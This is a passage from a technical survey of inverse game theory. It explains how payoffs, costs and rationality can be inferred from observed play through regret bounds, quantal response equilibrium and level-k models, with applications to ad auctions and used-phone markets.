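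Small budgets can also hide an agent's value. Jalaly and colleagues studied estate agents who bid to appear on the property website Zillow. To make an agent's budget last, the site entered the agent in only some of the auctions. Let *B* be the budget per available auction, and let *Q*(*b*) and *C*(*b*) be the expected number of ad displays and the expected cost per auction entered. When the budget runs out, the agent enters a share *B*/*C*(*b*) of the auctions and earns

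$$\frac{B}{C(b)}\big[vQ(b)-C(b)\big]=B\Big[v\,\frac{Q(b)}{C(b)}-1\Big].$$

Among bids that use up the budget, the best is the one that buys the most displays per dollar, whatever *v* is. The agent's choice between them therefore reveals almost nothing about *v*.

The inferred regret can still be useful. Zillow suggested a bid to each agent, and many ignored it. Jalaly and colleagues found that about half of those agents had more regret than they would have had by following the suggestion. The comparison favours the agents, because it uses the value that makes their own bids look best.

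### What the Bing auctions showed

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They chose nine advertisers in one industry who changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, and so probably used software. Each advertiser bid separately on many listings, which are pairs of an ad and a keyword. For each listing, the researchers picked the value that gave the smallest regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

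Bids averaged about 60 percent of the inferred value of a click. In each account, around 30 percent of the listings had almost no regret or negative regret. Regret can be negative because a bidder who adapts well can beat every fixed bid. For the other 70 percent, the smallest possible regret was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40 percent, which Nekipelov and colleagues interpret as the software still learning. The bid in one of these listings rose during the week, while the bid in a listing with less regret was steadier.

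Changing values are another possible explanation besides learning. The method assumes that a click's value stayed the same all week, so if an advertiser's value changed and its bids changed with it, the method could report regret where there was none. The advertisers may also have shaded their bids by less than the 40 percent figure suggests, because, as Jalaly and colleagues note, minimising regret relative to earnings favours high values.

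Nobody knew the Bing advertisers' true values, but later bids provide an indirect test of the inferred ones. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (Noti and Syrgkanis, 2020) used another large set of Bing data to predict bids. While conditions were stable, machine-learning methods trained on past bids did about as well as methods that first inferred values. When conditions changed, the machine-learning methods made large errors and the value-based methods predicted better.

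### Weighting values by their regret

The least-regret estimate ignores how regret changes around its minimum. Nisan and Noti (2018), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, instead average over all candidate values and give less weight to those that imply more regret. If *R*(θ) is the player's regret when the unknown payoff is θ, and *p*(θ) is the weight given to θ before seeing any data, the quantal regret estimate is

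$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,e^{-\lambda R(\theta)}\,\theta}{\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,e^{-\lambda R(\theta)}}.$$

The parameter λ sets how fast the weight falls as regret rises. At λ = 0 the data have no effect, and as λ grows the estimate approaches the least-regret value. Nisan and Noti suggest setting λ to 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest loss that players would notice, perhaps a few percent of a typical payoff. A candidate with Δ more regret than another then gets about 37 percent as much weight.

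They illustrate the method with an experiment by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura, in which people played a game for 200 rounds, each choosing between two actions. The table gives the row player's payoff for each outcome and the share of rounds in which that outcome occurred in one session. The analyst has to infer *x*.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | *x* (7%) | 0 (4%) |
| Down | 9 (61%) | 10 (28%) |

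The column player chose Left in 68 percent of rounds. In equilibrium the row player must be indifferent, so 0.68*x* = 0.68 × 9 + 0.32 × 10 = 9.32, which gives *x* ≈ 13.7.

For the regret methods, the analyst first computes what the row player earned, which is 0.07*x* + 0.61 × 9 + 0.28 × 10 = 0.07*x* + 8.29. Always playing Up would have earned 0.68*x*, and always playing Down would have earned 9.32. The regret is therefore

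$$R(x)=\max(0.68x,\;9.32)-(0.07x+8.29).$$

At *x* = 13 this is 0.12, and at *x* = 14 it is 0.25. Nisan and Noti consider only whole numbers, so the least-regret estimate is 13. If fractions were allowed, it would be 13.7, the same as the equilibrium estimate. They note that the two always coincide in games of this size, so assuming the least possible regret in these games is effectively the same as assuming equilibrium.

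However, the regret curve is steeper above 13.7 than below it. Each unit above 13.7 adds 0.61 to the regret, because Up would have been the better action and the player chose it in only 11 percent of rounds. Each unit below adds only 0.07, because the player usually chose Down, which would have been better. The regret per round would be 0.33 if the player's true *x* were 10 and 1.47 if it were 16. With λ = 3, these two candidates get weights of 0.37 and 0.01. Averaging over all whole numbers from 0 to 100 gives an estimate of about 10.2, close to the true value of 10 used in the experiment.

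The close match depends partly on λ and on the range of candidates. With λ = 1 the estimate would be about 8.9, and with λ = 10 about 12.3. If *x* is below 9, Up is worse than Down whatever the other player does, so an analyst might reasonably exclude those values, and the estimate would then be about 11.9. All three estimates are still closer to 10 than 13 and 13.7 are. Nisan and Noti also report that the method was more accurate than both alternatives across two sets of experiments.

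The formula has a Bayesian justification. If players produce a given sequence of actions with probability proportional to $e^{-\lambda R}$, Bayes' rule gives the weights above, and the weighted average minimises the expected squared error. The constant of proportionality must make the probabilities of all possible sequences sum to one, so it generally depends on θ. Nisan and Noti treat it as fixed and concede that this is not a realistic model of behaviour. Most sequences carry more regret when the stakes are higher, so the simplification probably biases the estimate towards low payoffs.

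Quantal regret also does not detect that a player is still learning. In the Row and Column example with Left at 80 percent, Row's regret rises equally fast as the candidate value moves above or below 1.25. The estimate moves towards the true value of 2 only if the analyst's range of candidates extends further above 1.25 than below it.

### Agents with private information

So far each agent has had one fixed value. But many agents have private information that changes from round to round, such as a shop's cost for the item it is selling today. The analyst sees the price but not the cost. Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, extend regret-based inference to this case and to games other than auctions.

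In their model, each round has a state, which can affect payoffs, and each agent receives a private signal before acting. They assume that regret shrinks to zero separately for each signal. For example, a seller should not be able to look back at all the days when its cost was $200 and find a fixed price that would have earned more on those days.

The corresponding solution concept is the Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium. It is a distribution ν over actions *a*, signals *t* and states ω that meets two conditions. The signals and states must occur with their true frequencies. And no agent who knows only their own signal may gain by committing in advance to one fixed action:

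$$\sum_{a,\,t_{-i},\,\omega}\nu(a,t_i,t_{-i},\omega)\big[u_i(a,\omega)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i},\omega)\big]\ge 0\quad\text{for every } t_i \text{ and } a_i'.$$

Lomys and Magnolfi prove that every agent's regret vanishes if and only if the record of actions, signals and states converges to the set of these equilibria. Without private signals or changing states, they are the ordinary coarse correlated equilibria.

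An analyst can infer a seller's hidden costs from its prices. Suppose that a phone has a 10 percent chance of selling each day at $300 and a 6 percent chance at $350. If the phone cost the seller *c*, the expected daily profits are 0.10(300 − *c*) and 0.06(350 − *c*), which are equal at *c* = $225. A seller without regret charges $350 only for phones that cost at least $225. If it charges $350 on 30 percent of days, then its cost is above $225 on about 30 percent of days. To estimate how far above, the analyst needs more price levels or an assumption about the shape of the cost distribution.

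In general, the analyst tries many candidate cost distributions. For each one, an optimisation routine checks whether some Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium would produce the observed frequencies of actions. The estimate is the set of candidates that pass.

### Confidence regions when play never settles

Standard statistical methods assume that the data are independent draws from one distribution, which the observed frequencies approach as the sample grows. When agents are learning, the observed frequencies of their play must approach the set of equilibria, but they may never converge to a single point in that set. If they don't, there is no single distribution to estimate, and the usual formulas for confidence intervals do not apply.

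Lomys and Magnolfi instead use the speed of learning. For many learning algorithms, theorists have proved upper bounds on expected regret after *N* rounds. Lomys and Magnolfi relax the equilibrium conditions by an amount based on such a bound and keep every parameter value that satisfies the relaxed conditions. If the agents' expected regret is within the bound, the resulting region contains the true parameters with at least the chosen probability, such as 95 percent.

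Without strong assumptions about the environment, the allowance starts out large and shrinks like 1/√*N*, because the bounds must hold even against an opponent trying to fool the algorithm. Lomys and Magnolfi use Markov's inequality to turn a bound on expected regret into one that holds with 95 percent probability. This divides the allowance by 0.05, making it 20 times larger.

Lomys and Magnolfi tested this on two simulated sellers whose costs had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. After 500,000 rounds, the region still allowed standard deviations as high as 9.3. After 4 million, it limited the mean to between 2.83 and 3.15 and the standard deviation to between 0.83 and 1.61. The sellers learned much faster than the worst-case bound guarantees. When they based the allowance on regrets from repeated simulations, 100,000 rounds were enough for a much smaller region. An analyst of real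 data can do the same only with good reason to believe that the real agents learn as fast as the simulated ones.

### Markups on used phones

Lomys and Magnolfi applied their method to Swappa, an online marketplace where independent sellers offer used phones. From July to December 2023 they recorded daily iPhone prices from 4,980 sellers. They estimated costs for the two largest sellers, each with more than 10,000 daily price observations, because these two seemed the most likely to use pricing software.

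To compare different phone models, they measured each price and cost relative to the price of the same model at Decluttr, which buys and resells used phones. The two sellers' average costs came out roughly $56 to $91 below Decluttr's prices. Their average markups were between $21 and $51 a phone, or about 4 to 10 percent of an average price of $505.

Markups at Gazelle, another company that buys and resells phones, appeared to be higher. For one version of the iPhone 13, they were $82 to $136, compared with $29 to $69 for the two Swappa sellers. The difference is less clear for older phones. For an iPhone 11, Gazelle's range of $58 to $83 overlaps with one Swappa seller's range of $52 to $76. Gazelle's range also depends on an assumption that shipping and refurbishing add 10 to 30 percent to what it pays for a phone.

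The application is simpler than the theory behind it. Lomys and Magnolfi summarise all of a seller's competitors by a single price level that varies at random, which turns the game into a separate decision problem for each seller. They also assume that sellers can work out what other prices would have earned, which justifies a much smaller allowance for regret. Relaxing these assumptions had little effect on the results. But they had no records of actual costs to compare with the estimates, and no direct evidence that the sellers used software of this kind.

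### When capable agents have high regret

Regret holds everyone else's actions fixed, but the others might have responded to a change. Suppose that two players of the earlier prisoner's dilemma cooperate in every round because each expects the other to retaliate against defection. Each earns 3 a round, but always defecting against the recorded actions would have earned 5, so each has a regret of 2 despite doing well by their own standards. An analyst who didn't know the payoff for mutual cooperation and assumed low regret would estimate it at about 5 or more, rather than 3.

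In a market, the same mistake makes collusion look like high costs. Suppose a seller sells 20 − *p* units at a price of *p* while its rival keeps to its usual price. If each unit costs 4, the best price is 12, which earns 64. Two sellers who have learned to keep prices high might each charge 15, which earns 55 and leaves a regret of 9. But 15 would be the best price if each unit cost 10. An analyst who does not know the cost and chooses the one that gives the least regret will therefore infer a cost of 10 and find no sign of collusion.

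This matters for proposals to audit pricing algorithms. Hartline describes a test that a seller fails if no possible cost would give the seller low swap regret. In simulations of Q-learning, a common trial-and-error algorithm, the test sometimes missed prices above the competitive level because they looked competitive for a seller with higher costs. Independent evidence of costs, such as invoices, would help detect these prices. Lomys and Magnolfi recommend their method mainly for markets with many sellers, where collusion is harder to sustain.

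Low regret does not guarantee competitive prices either. In the textbook model of price competition, sellers of identical goods undercut each other until the price equals the cost. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (2026) shows that two sellers can both have low regret while the average price stays above cost, though the gap may be very small.

Side payments cause a different problem because they change the agents' payoffs without appearing in the auction data. According to *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), regret-minimising bidders in second-price auctions already pay less than they would if everyone bid their true value. If the bidders can also pay one another, the auctioneer's revenue can fall to zero. An analyst who saw only the auction data would miss part of the cost term in the inequality.

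### Owners who mislead their own agents

Even when a learning algorithm has low regret, its objective may differ from its owner's. Advertisers typically enter a value per click into bidding software, which then bids for them. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) asked whether owners should report their true values, and found that often they should not, because the other agents learn from how the owner's agent behaves.

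In one of their games, the row player earns 1 more from Bottom than from Top, whatever the column player does. The column player prefers Left against Bottom and Right against Top. The row player's payoffs are as follows.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom | 2 | 4 |

If both owners are truthful, the agents learn to play (Bottom, Left), and the row player earns 2. Now suppose the row player's owner tells the agent that (Top, Left) is worth 5 instead of 1. In the only equilibrium of the game with this false payoff, the row agent plays Top and Bottom equally often, and the column agent plays Left a quarter of the time. The row player's true average payoff rises to 3, because the column agent now usually plays Right. An analyst who assumes low regret would infer the false payoff of 5.

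Misreporting can also distort estimates of profit. In another example from Kolumbus and Nisan, two firms choose how much to produce, the price is 1 minus total output, and the true cost is 0.5 per unit. If both owners are truthful, each firm produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. If one owner tells its agent that the cost is 3/8, the agent produces more, the rival's agent produces less, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. The rival has the same incentive to misreport, and when both owners choose their reports strategically, each reports a cost of 0.4, and each firm produces 0.2 and earns only 1/50.

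The price is then 0.6. An analyst who chose the cost that minimizes regret would infer a cost of 0.4 and a markup of 0.2, twice the true markup of 0.1. More data would not correct the error, because the agents have no regret under the costs they were told. Under the true cost, each firm has a regret of 0.0025, about 11 percent of what its best fixed output would have earned, so a rationalizable set with that much tolerance would include the true cost.

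If the analyst only wants to predict what the software will do next, the reported objective may be the right one to recover. It is a poor basis for predicting the effect of new rules, since owners may change their reports in response. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan found that owners do best to report their true values to their agents in first-price auctions, but can gain by misreporting in second-price auctions. Bing used a generalised second-price format, so some of the values inferred from its auctions may be those advertisers reported to their software rather than their true values.

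## Modelling noisy choice

Regret-based methods limit how much a player loses through mistakes, whatever those mistakes are. Models of noisy choice are more specific. They assume that players make a mistake less often the more it costs them. In the standard version, logit quantal response, player *i* takes action $a_i$ with probability

$$\pi_i(a_i)=\frac{e^{\lambda \bar u_i(a_i)}}{\sum_{a_i'}e^{\lambda \bar u_i(a_i')}},$$

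where $\bar u_i(a_i)$ is the action's expected payoff against the others' strategies. The rationality parameter λ sets how strongly payoffs affect choice. (Quantal regret also has a λ, but uses it to weight candidate payoffs, not to describe how players choose.) At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as λ grows the player approaches a best response. With two actions, the log-odds of taking one of them are λ times its advantage in expected payoff. If λ = 2 and one action is worth 0.5 more than the other, the player takes it 73 percent of the time.

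The same formula results if the player adds an independent error, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to each action's expected payoff and takes the action with the highest total. The error can represent a miscalculation or something the player cares about that the analyst has left out.

### Equilibrium among noisy players

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, applied this idea to several players at once. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player responds noisily to the others' actual strategies, which are noisy too. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always exists. As the noise in the logit version shrinks, the quantal response equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, and in almost every game this process selects a single Nash equilibrium.

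A logit equilibrium differs from a Nash equilibrium with noise added. Suppose that *v* = 4 in the Row and Column game, so that in the Nash equilibrium Row plays Up half the time and Column plays Left a quarter of the time. If both players followed these strategies but occasionally chose at random, Left would become somewhat more frequent and Up would stay at 50 percent. But once Left is more frequent, Up earns more than Down, so a player who responds to payoffs will play Up more often. In the logit equilibrium with λ = 2, Row plays Up 67 percent of the time and Column plays Left 34 percent of the time. Up then earns 1.35 and Down earns 1, so the log-odds of Up are 2 × 0.35 = 0.7, which is a probability of 67 percent.

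With *v* = 2, both players mix evenly in the logit equilibrium, so raising *v* from 2 to 4 makes Row play Up more often. In the Nash equilibrium, Row's strategy does not change. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) prove in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the same effect occurs in a similar game under much weaker assumptions than the logit formula, and they cite several experiments in which people behaved this way. The feedback between players can also be much larger. In the traveller's dilemma, two people each name an amount, both receive the lower of the two, and whoever named it gets a bonus at the other's expense. In the Nash equilibrium, both name the lowest amount allowed. For some bonus sizes, players in the logit equilibrium almost always name amounts near the highest allowed.

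### Fitting the model

Let $n_i(a_i)$ be the number of times player *i* took action $a_i$, and let θ be the unknown payoff parameters. The log-likelihood is

$$\ell(\theta,\lambda)=\sum_i\sum_{a_i}n_i(a_i)\,\log\pi_i(a_i;\theta,\lambda),$$

where π is the quantal response equilibrium under θ and λ. The analyst looks for the parameters that maximise it. In most experiments the researchers set the payoffs themselves, so they have only λ to estimate.

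A simple way to fit unknown payoffs is to replace the other players' equilibrium strategies with the observed frequencies of their actions. Each player then faces an ordinary choice between actions, and with two actions the fit is a logistic regression. The alternative is to compute the equilibrium for each candidate θ and adjust θ to improve the likelihood. This uses everything the model implies and works even when the analyst observes only some of the players, but the analyst has to know how the equilibrium changes with θ.

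Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, worked this out for two-player zero-sum games. Write the equilibrium conditions as *F*(π, θ) = 0. When θ changes slightly, π must change so that the conditions still hold, which gives

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\theta}=-\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial \pi}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}.$$

The analyst computes the equilibrium once, solves one system of linear equations and takes a step in the direction that raises the likelihood. In the example with *v* = 4 and λ = 2, the formula correctly shows that raising *v* by 0.1 raises the frequency of Up by 0.6 percentage points. The increase would be 1.5 points if Column did not react by playing Left less often.

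Because this calculation only needs derivatives, the game can be one component of a larger neural network, such as one that predicts payoffs from the weather. Ling and colleagues also extended the method to sequential games. In one-card poker with 13 cards, each player has about 67 million (2²⁶) complete plans, but the method needs only 52 numbers per player. They tested a four-card version with a stacked deck and inferred the odds of each card from the bets. Since players bet according to what they believe about the deck, the method would recover their beliefs even if they were wrong. In another test, a defender divided five guards between two targets, and the method inferred the value of each target from the defender's choices alone.

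All the players in these tests were simulated and followed the model exactly, with λ fixed at 1. Even so, in a version of rock-paper-scissors, increasing the data from 2,000 to 5,000 observations improved the predicted strategies but not the estimated payoffs. Ling and colleagues note that a payoff table with *n* rows and *m* columns has *nm* unknowns, while the equilibrium gives only about *n* + *m* equations, so the payoffs need to be described with fewer parameters.

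The likelihood is also ambiguous if the same parameters allow several equilibria. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they choose the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. Up to λ = 2, the only logit equilibrium is for both to choose each side with probability 1/2. Above λ = 2, there are two more, in which both usually choose left or both usually choose right. Two-player zero-sum games do not have this problem, because their logit equilibrium is unique.

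*Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Yu, Salfity and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition under which the logit equilibrium is unique for every λ, in games with any number of players. The condition is that *C* + *C*ᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, where *C* is the matrix of costs that each player's actions impose on every player, including themselves. In an ordinary game, where a player's own mixing does not change what each action costs, this holds only if the interaction between every pair of players is zero-sum. When the condition fails, there may be more than one equilibrium, but using observed frequencies avoids this problem because they already reflect the equilibrium the players are in.

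### Confusing rationality with payoffs

Let *p* be the frequency with which Column plays Left. Up earns *vp* and Down earns 1, so

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{Up})}{\Pr(\text{Down})}=\lambda(vp-1).$$

Suppose that *p* = 0.8 and Row plays Up about 77 percent of the time, which is log-odds of 1.2. Then λ = 2 and *v* = 2 fit perfectly, as do λ = 1 and *v* = 2.75, or λ = 4 and *v* = 1.625. Even with more rounds at the same *p*, we could not tell whether Row cares a lot about (Up, Left) and chooses carelessly, or cares less and chooses more carefully.

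The distinction matters for prediction. If a rule change raises the payoff of Down to 1.5 and Column keeps playing Left 80 percent of the time, the log-odds of Up fall by 0.5λ. The model then predicts Up 67 percent of the time if λ = 1, 55 percent if λ = 2 and 31 percent if λ = 4.

Observing Row at a second value of *p* resolves the ambiguity. Suppose that Row plays Up half the time when *p* = 0.5. The log-odds are then zero, so 0.5*v* = 1 and *v* = 2. Substituting this into the first observation gives λ × 0.6 = 1.2, so λ = 2. This works only because the analyst knows that Down's payoff is 1. If that payoff were an unknown amount *d*, the two observations would give λ*v* = 4 and λ*d* = 2. The analyst would learn that *v* is twice *d*, but not the size of either.

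Something outside Row's control must change *p*. If both players' payoffs stayed the same, the two observations could not both be equilibria, because Column would not play Left 80 percent of the time against a Row that usually plays Up. Both could be equilibria if someone paid Column an extra 1.23 each time it played Left during one of the periods. The analyst must also assume that Row's λ and payoffs were the same in both periods.

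The analyst can also assume that both players have the same λ. In the equilibrium with *v* = 4, Column's log-odds of Left are −0.67. Given Column's known payoffs, these log-odds equal λ(1 − 2 × 0.668), so λ = 2. The analyst can then solve for *v* from Row's behaviour. But Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, report that a shared λ did not fit the data from experiments with asymmetric two-by-two games, and that the researchers proposed letting λ differ between players.

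Allowing for noise does not correct for learning either, although some learning rules settle into noisy choice of this kind. In the earlier stretch of play, Row split evenly while Column played Left 80 percent of the time. An even split means log-odds of zero, so for any positive λ the estimate is again *v* = 1.25 instead of 2. If Left then falls to 60 percent and Row still splits evenly, no positive λ fits both blocks. The best fit is λ = 0, which would mean that Row ignores payoffs and *v* could be anything. A near-zero estimate of λ for a player who seems competent is therefore a sign that the model may be wrong.

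### Estimating both at once

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, estimate payoffs and rationality together in two-player zero-sum games. They describe the noise by a temperature τ = 1/λ, which is the same for both players, and assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights θ. If the players have *m* and *n* actions, comparing each action with a reference action gives *m* + *n* − 2 equations, which together are

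$$X\theta=\tau y.$$

Here *y* contains the log-odds of each action relative to the reference action, and *X* contains the corresponding differences in average features. The analyst can compute both from the observed frequencies. Doubling both θ and τ leaves every equation true, so Virk and colleagues assume that the length of the vector θ is known and set it to 1. They prove that θ and τ are then unique if and only if the columns of *X* are linearly independent and the players do not mix evenly over all their actions. If both players have ten actions, there are 18 equations, which is enough for a handful of features but not for a full table of 100 payoffs.

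The estimator applies least squares to find θ/τ. Since θ has length 1, the length of this solution is 1/τ, which separates the two. With *N* independent observations, the errors in θ and τ are, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{(m+n)\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The guarantee requires every action to have a minimum probability, because the logarithm of a very small frequency is unreliable. When the columns of *X* are not independent, Virk and colleagues construct a confidence set for all the parameters that fit. This construction requires an upper limit on τ.

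They simulated games with ten actions per player, five features and a true temperature of 2, and compared their estimates with those of an earlier method that requires the temperature as an input. With 10,000 observations, the average errors in θ were as follows:

| Temperature | Error in θ |
|---|---|
| Estimated | 0.12 |
| Assumed to be 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Assumed to be 1 | 0.50 |
| Assumed to be 4 | 1.04 |

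The large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. Assuming a temperature of 1 instead of 2 halves the estimate of θ, and since the true θ has length 1, that alone produces an error of 0.5. Assuming a temperature of 4 doubles the estimate and produces an error of 1. Both methods get the relative weights of the features from the same least-squares step. The new method does slightly better than the old method does with the correct temperature, because the new method is given the length of θ.

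So the method replaces one piece of prior knowledge with another, the length of the payoff vector. When Virk and colleagues gave it a length between a tenth and ten times the true one, the relative weights remained accurate, but the estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor as the length. An analyst will rarely know this length, but a known sum of money, like Down's payoff of 1, can fix the scale just as well. Virk and colleagues also extended the method to games that move between states. In simulations with eight states, the error again fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*, even when they had to estimate how actions affect the next state. They did not test the method on players who depart from the model, or on human data.

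### Why noise can help

If a perfectly rational player never takes an action, their behaviour doesn't reveal how bad that action is for them. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can be a serious problem. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it, as when a platform sets prices and shoppers decide what to buy.

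| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays 1 | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| Leader plays 2 | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

A rational follower always plays B, so the leader should play 2 and need not know what A is worth to the follower. Estimates of λ from previous experiments range from about 4 to 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1, and one estimate is 7.6. At λ = 7.6, the follower plays A 32 percent of the time, so the leader loses about 31 on average by playing 2 and gains about 32 by playing 1. Because the follower sometimes plays A, the leader can also divide the log-odds of A by λ to learn that the follower's payoff is 0.1 lower from A than from B.

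Wu and colleagues turn this into a general guarantee. If a leader with *m* actions could observe the follower's exact response probabilities, *m* linearly independent leader strategies would be enough to recover the follower's payoffs, up to the usual added term for each leader action. This number does not depend on how many actions the follower has. If the leader sees only single choices, the number of observations needed is, up to a constant factor,

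$$\frac{m\log(mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where *n* is the number of follower actions and ρ is the probability of the follower's rarest response. The average error in the payoffs is then at most ε/λ, with probability at least 1 − δ. For perfectly rational followers, the earlier methods that Wu and colleagues cite can need exponentially many observations in the worst case.

More noise helps the leader estimate payoffs only up to a point. Suppose that a follower has two actions whose payoffs differ by 0.5, and the leader wants to estimate this gap with a standard error of 0.05. At λ = 1, the leader needs about 1,700 observations because choices depend only weakly on payoffs. The leader needs about 240 at λ = 4 and 4,700 at λ = 16. At λ = 40, the follower chooses the worse action so rarely that the leader needs more than 120 million.

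In simulations with ten actions per player, Wu and colleagues found that a leader learned more by repeating its ten pure strategies than by spreading the same number of observations over hundreds or thousands of random mixtures. When a follower was so rational that it gave only one response to a pure strategy, mixing that strategy with a random one helped, because the mixture brought the follower closer to indifference. This benefit faded as the follower's rationality, λ, rose further. They could not get access to existing data on human players. Their method also needs λ in advance, and if the true value is 4 and the leader assumes 8, every estimated payoff difference will be half its true size.

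### Whether quantal response can fit anything

These methods rely on the logit formula, which makes a strong assumption about the errors. Haile and colleagues proved that without such an assumption, quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in a single game, as long as every action is played with positive probability. This is true if the errors can either be correlated or have different distributions for different actions, even if they average zero.

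Goeree and colleagues give an example with one player, who chooses between options worth 1 and 2. The second option has no error, and the first has an error of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The error averages zero, but the first option appears to be worth 3 90 percent of the time, so the player chooses it that often even though it is worse. Other probabilities could make the player choose the worse option with any other frequency.

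In most experiments, where researchers know the payoffs, this means a good fit may be weak evidence for the model. The problem is more serious for inverse game theory, where the payoffs are unknown. If payoffs do not restrict behaviour, then, as Haile and colleagues point out, data from one game contain no information about the payoffs.

Goeree and colleagues replied by restricting how players respond instead of specifying the errors. In a regular quantal response equilibrium, every action has positive probability, probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, an action becomes more likely if its payoff rises, and better actions are more likely than worse ones. In a matching-pennies game where one of Row's wins pays 9 instead of 1, only a sixth of all possible pairs of choice frequencies satisfy these conditions.

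The last condition gives a bound on *v* even when λ is unknown. If Row plays Up more than half the time, Up must earn more than Down, so *v* is greater than 1/*p*. If Row plays Up less than half the time, *v* is less than 1/*p*. An analyst who observes Row at several values of *p* can therefore bracket *v* by finding where Row switches from mostly Down to mostly Up.

The condition can fail if some actions have much noisier payoffs than others. If three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the first has a large error while the others have tiny ones, a player will take the first and third about equally often and the second almost never. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave like this. Researchers have since continued to look for restrictions weaker than the logit formula. In *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and colleagues predict a set of outcomes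 without choosing a functional form, and *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* adds symmetry across players and actions to the regularity conditions.

Haile and colleagues suggest comparing behaviour across games while assuming that the distribution of errors stays the same. For example, if a player takes three actions 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, removing the third action should not make either of the others less frequent. This test works only if the other players' behaviour does not change, so it suits experiments in which only one player's payoffs depend on what the others do, or in which that player moves first.

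Errors probably do not stay the same from game to game. Researchers usually estimate a new λ for each version of an experiment, and Haile and colleagues cite studies in which a single error distribution predicted poorly across games, or in which the best-fitting distribution changed as players gained experience. Errors may also grow with the stakes. Goeree and colleagues describe an experiment with payoffs ranging from a few dollars to several hundred, in which choices became no less variable as the stakes rose. A power law, in which choice depends on the ratios of payoffs, fitted better than a rule based on their differences.

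Row played Up 50 percent of the time when *p* = 0.5 and 77 percent of the time when *p* = 0.8. Both models fit these observations, and both give *v* = 2. But if someone tripled all of Row's payoffs while Column played Left 80 percent of the time, the logit model would predict Up 97 percent of the time, while the power law would still predict 77 percent.

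## Modelling limited reasoning and systematic bias

In a quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes but still know how often the others take each action. People playing a game for the first time have to guess these frequencies. If many of them guess wrongly in the same way, their choices differ from equilibrium in a pattern that random errors would not produce.

### Reading a choice as a depth of reasoning

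One action dominates another if it never earns less and sometimes earns more. Iterated elimination of dominated actions removes every dominated action from a game, then repeats this on the smaller game until no dominated actions remain. In the Row and Column game, Down dominates Up if *v* is below 1. Once Up is gone, Column does better with Left, so only (Down, Left) remains. If *v* is above 1, no action is dominated.

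In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Two-thirds of the average can't exceed 66.7, so 66.7 dominates every higher guess. If nobody guesses above 66.7, the target can't exceed 44.4, which rules out guesses above 44.4. Repeating this reasoning leaves only 0, the Nash equilibrium. But in Rosemarie Nagel's original experiment, first guesses clustered near 37, as Teo (2026) recounts in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*.

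The level-k model assumes that people stop after a few steps. A level-0 player does not think about the others and usually, in these models, picks at random, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player believes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22.2. An analyst who sees a guess of *g* can therefore estimate the player's depth as

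$$k=\frac{\ln(50/g)}{\ln(3/2)}.$$

A guess of 22 gives a depth of about 2, and a guess of 37 gives 0.74.

The estimated depth depends on the starting point. If players think an unreflective person would guess 75, they need two steps to reach 33.3. Depth also measures what players expect of others, which may have little to do with how far they can reason. Someone who has read about Nagel's experiment and expects an average of 37 should guess about 25. The formula gives this person a depth of 1.7, even if they know the equilibrium is 0.

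In the cognitive hierarchy model, players believe that the other players are a mixture of all lower levels. The levels usually follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ. If τ = 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40 percent of the others to be at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. Their average guess would be 40, so the level-2 player guesses 26.7 instead of 22.2.

In some games, players' actions don't reveal their depth of reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, give the example of two players who each claim part of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims exceed the pool. A level-1 player claims whatever a level-0 player would leave. A level-2 player claims whatever a level-1 player would leave, which is the same as the level-0 claim, so their claims don't distinguish level-2 players from level-0 players. Zhang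 and Sarkar recommend games in which each level up to some maximum chooses a different action.

### Which model predicts people best

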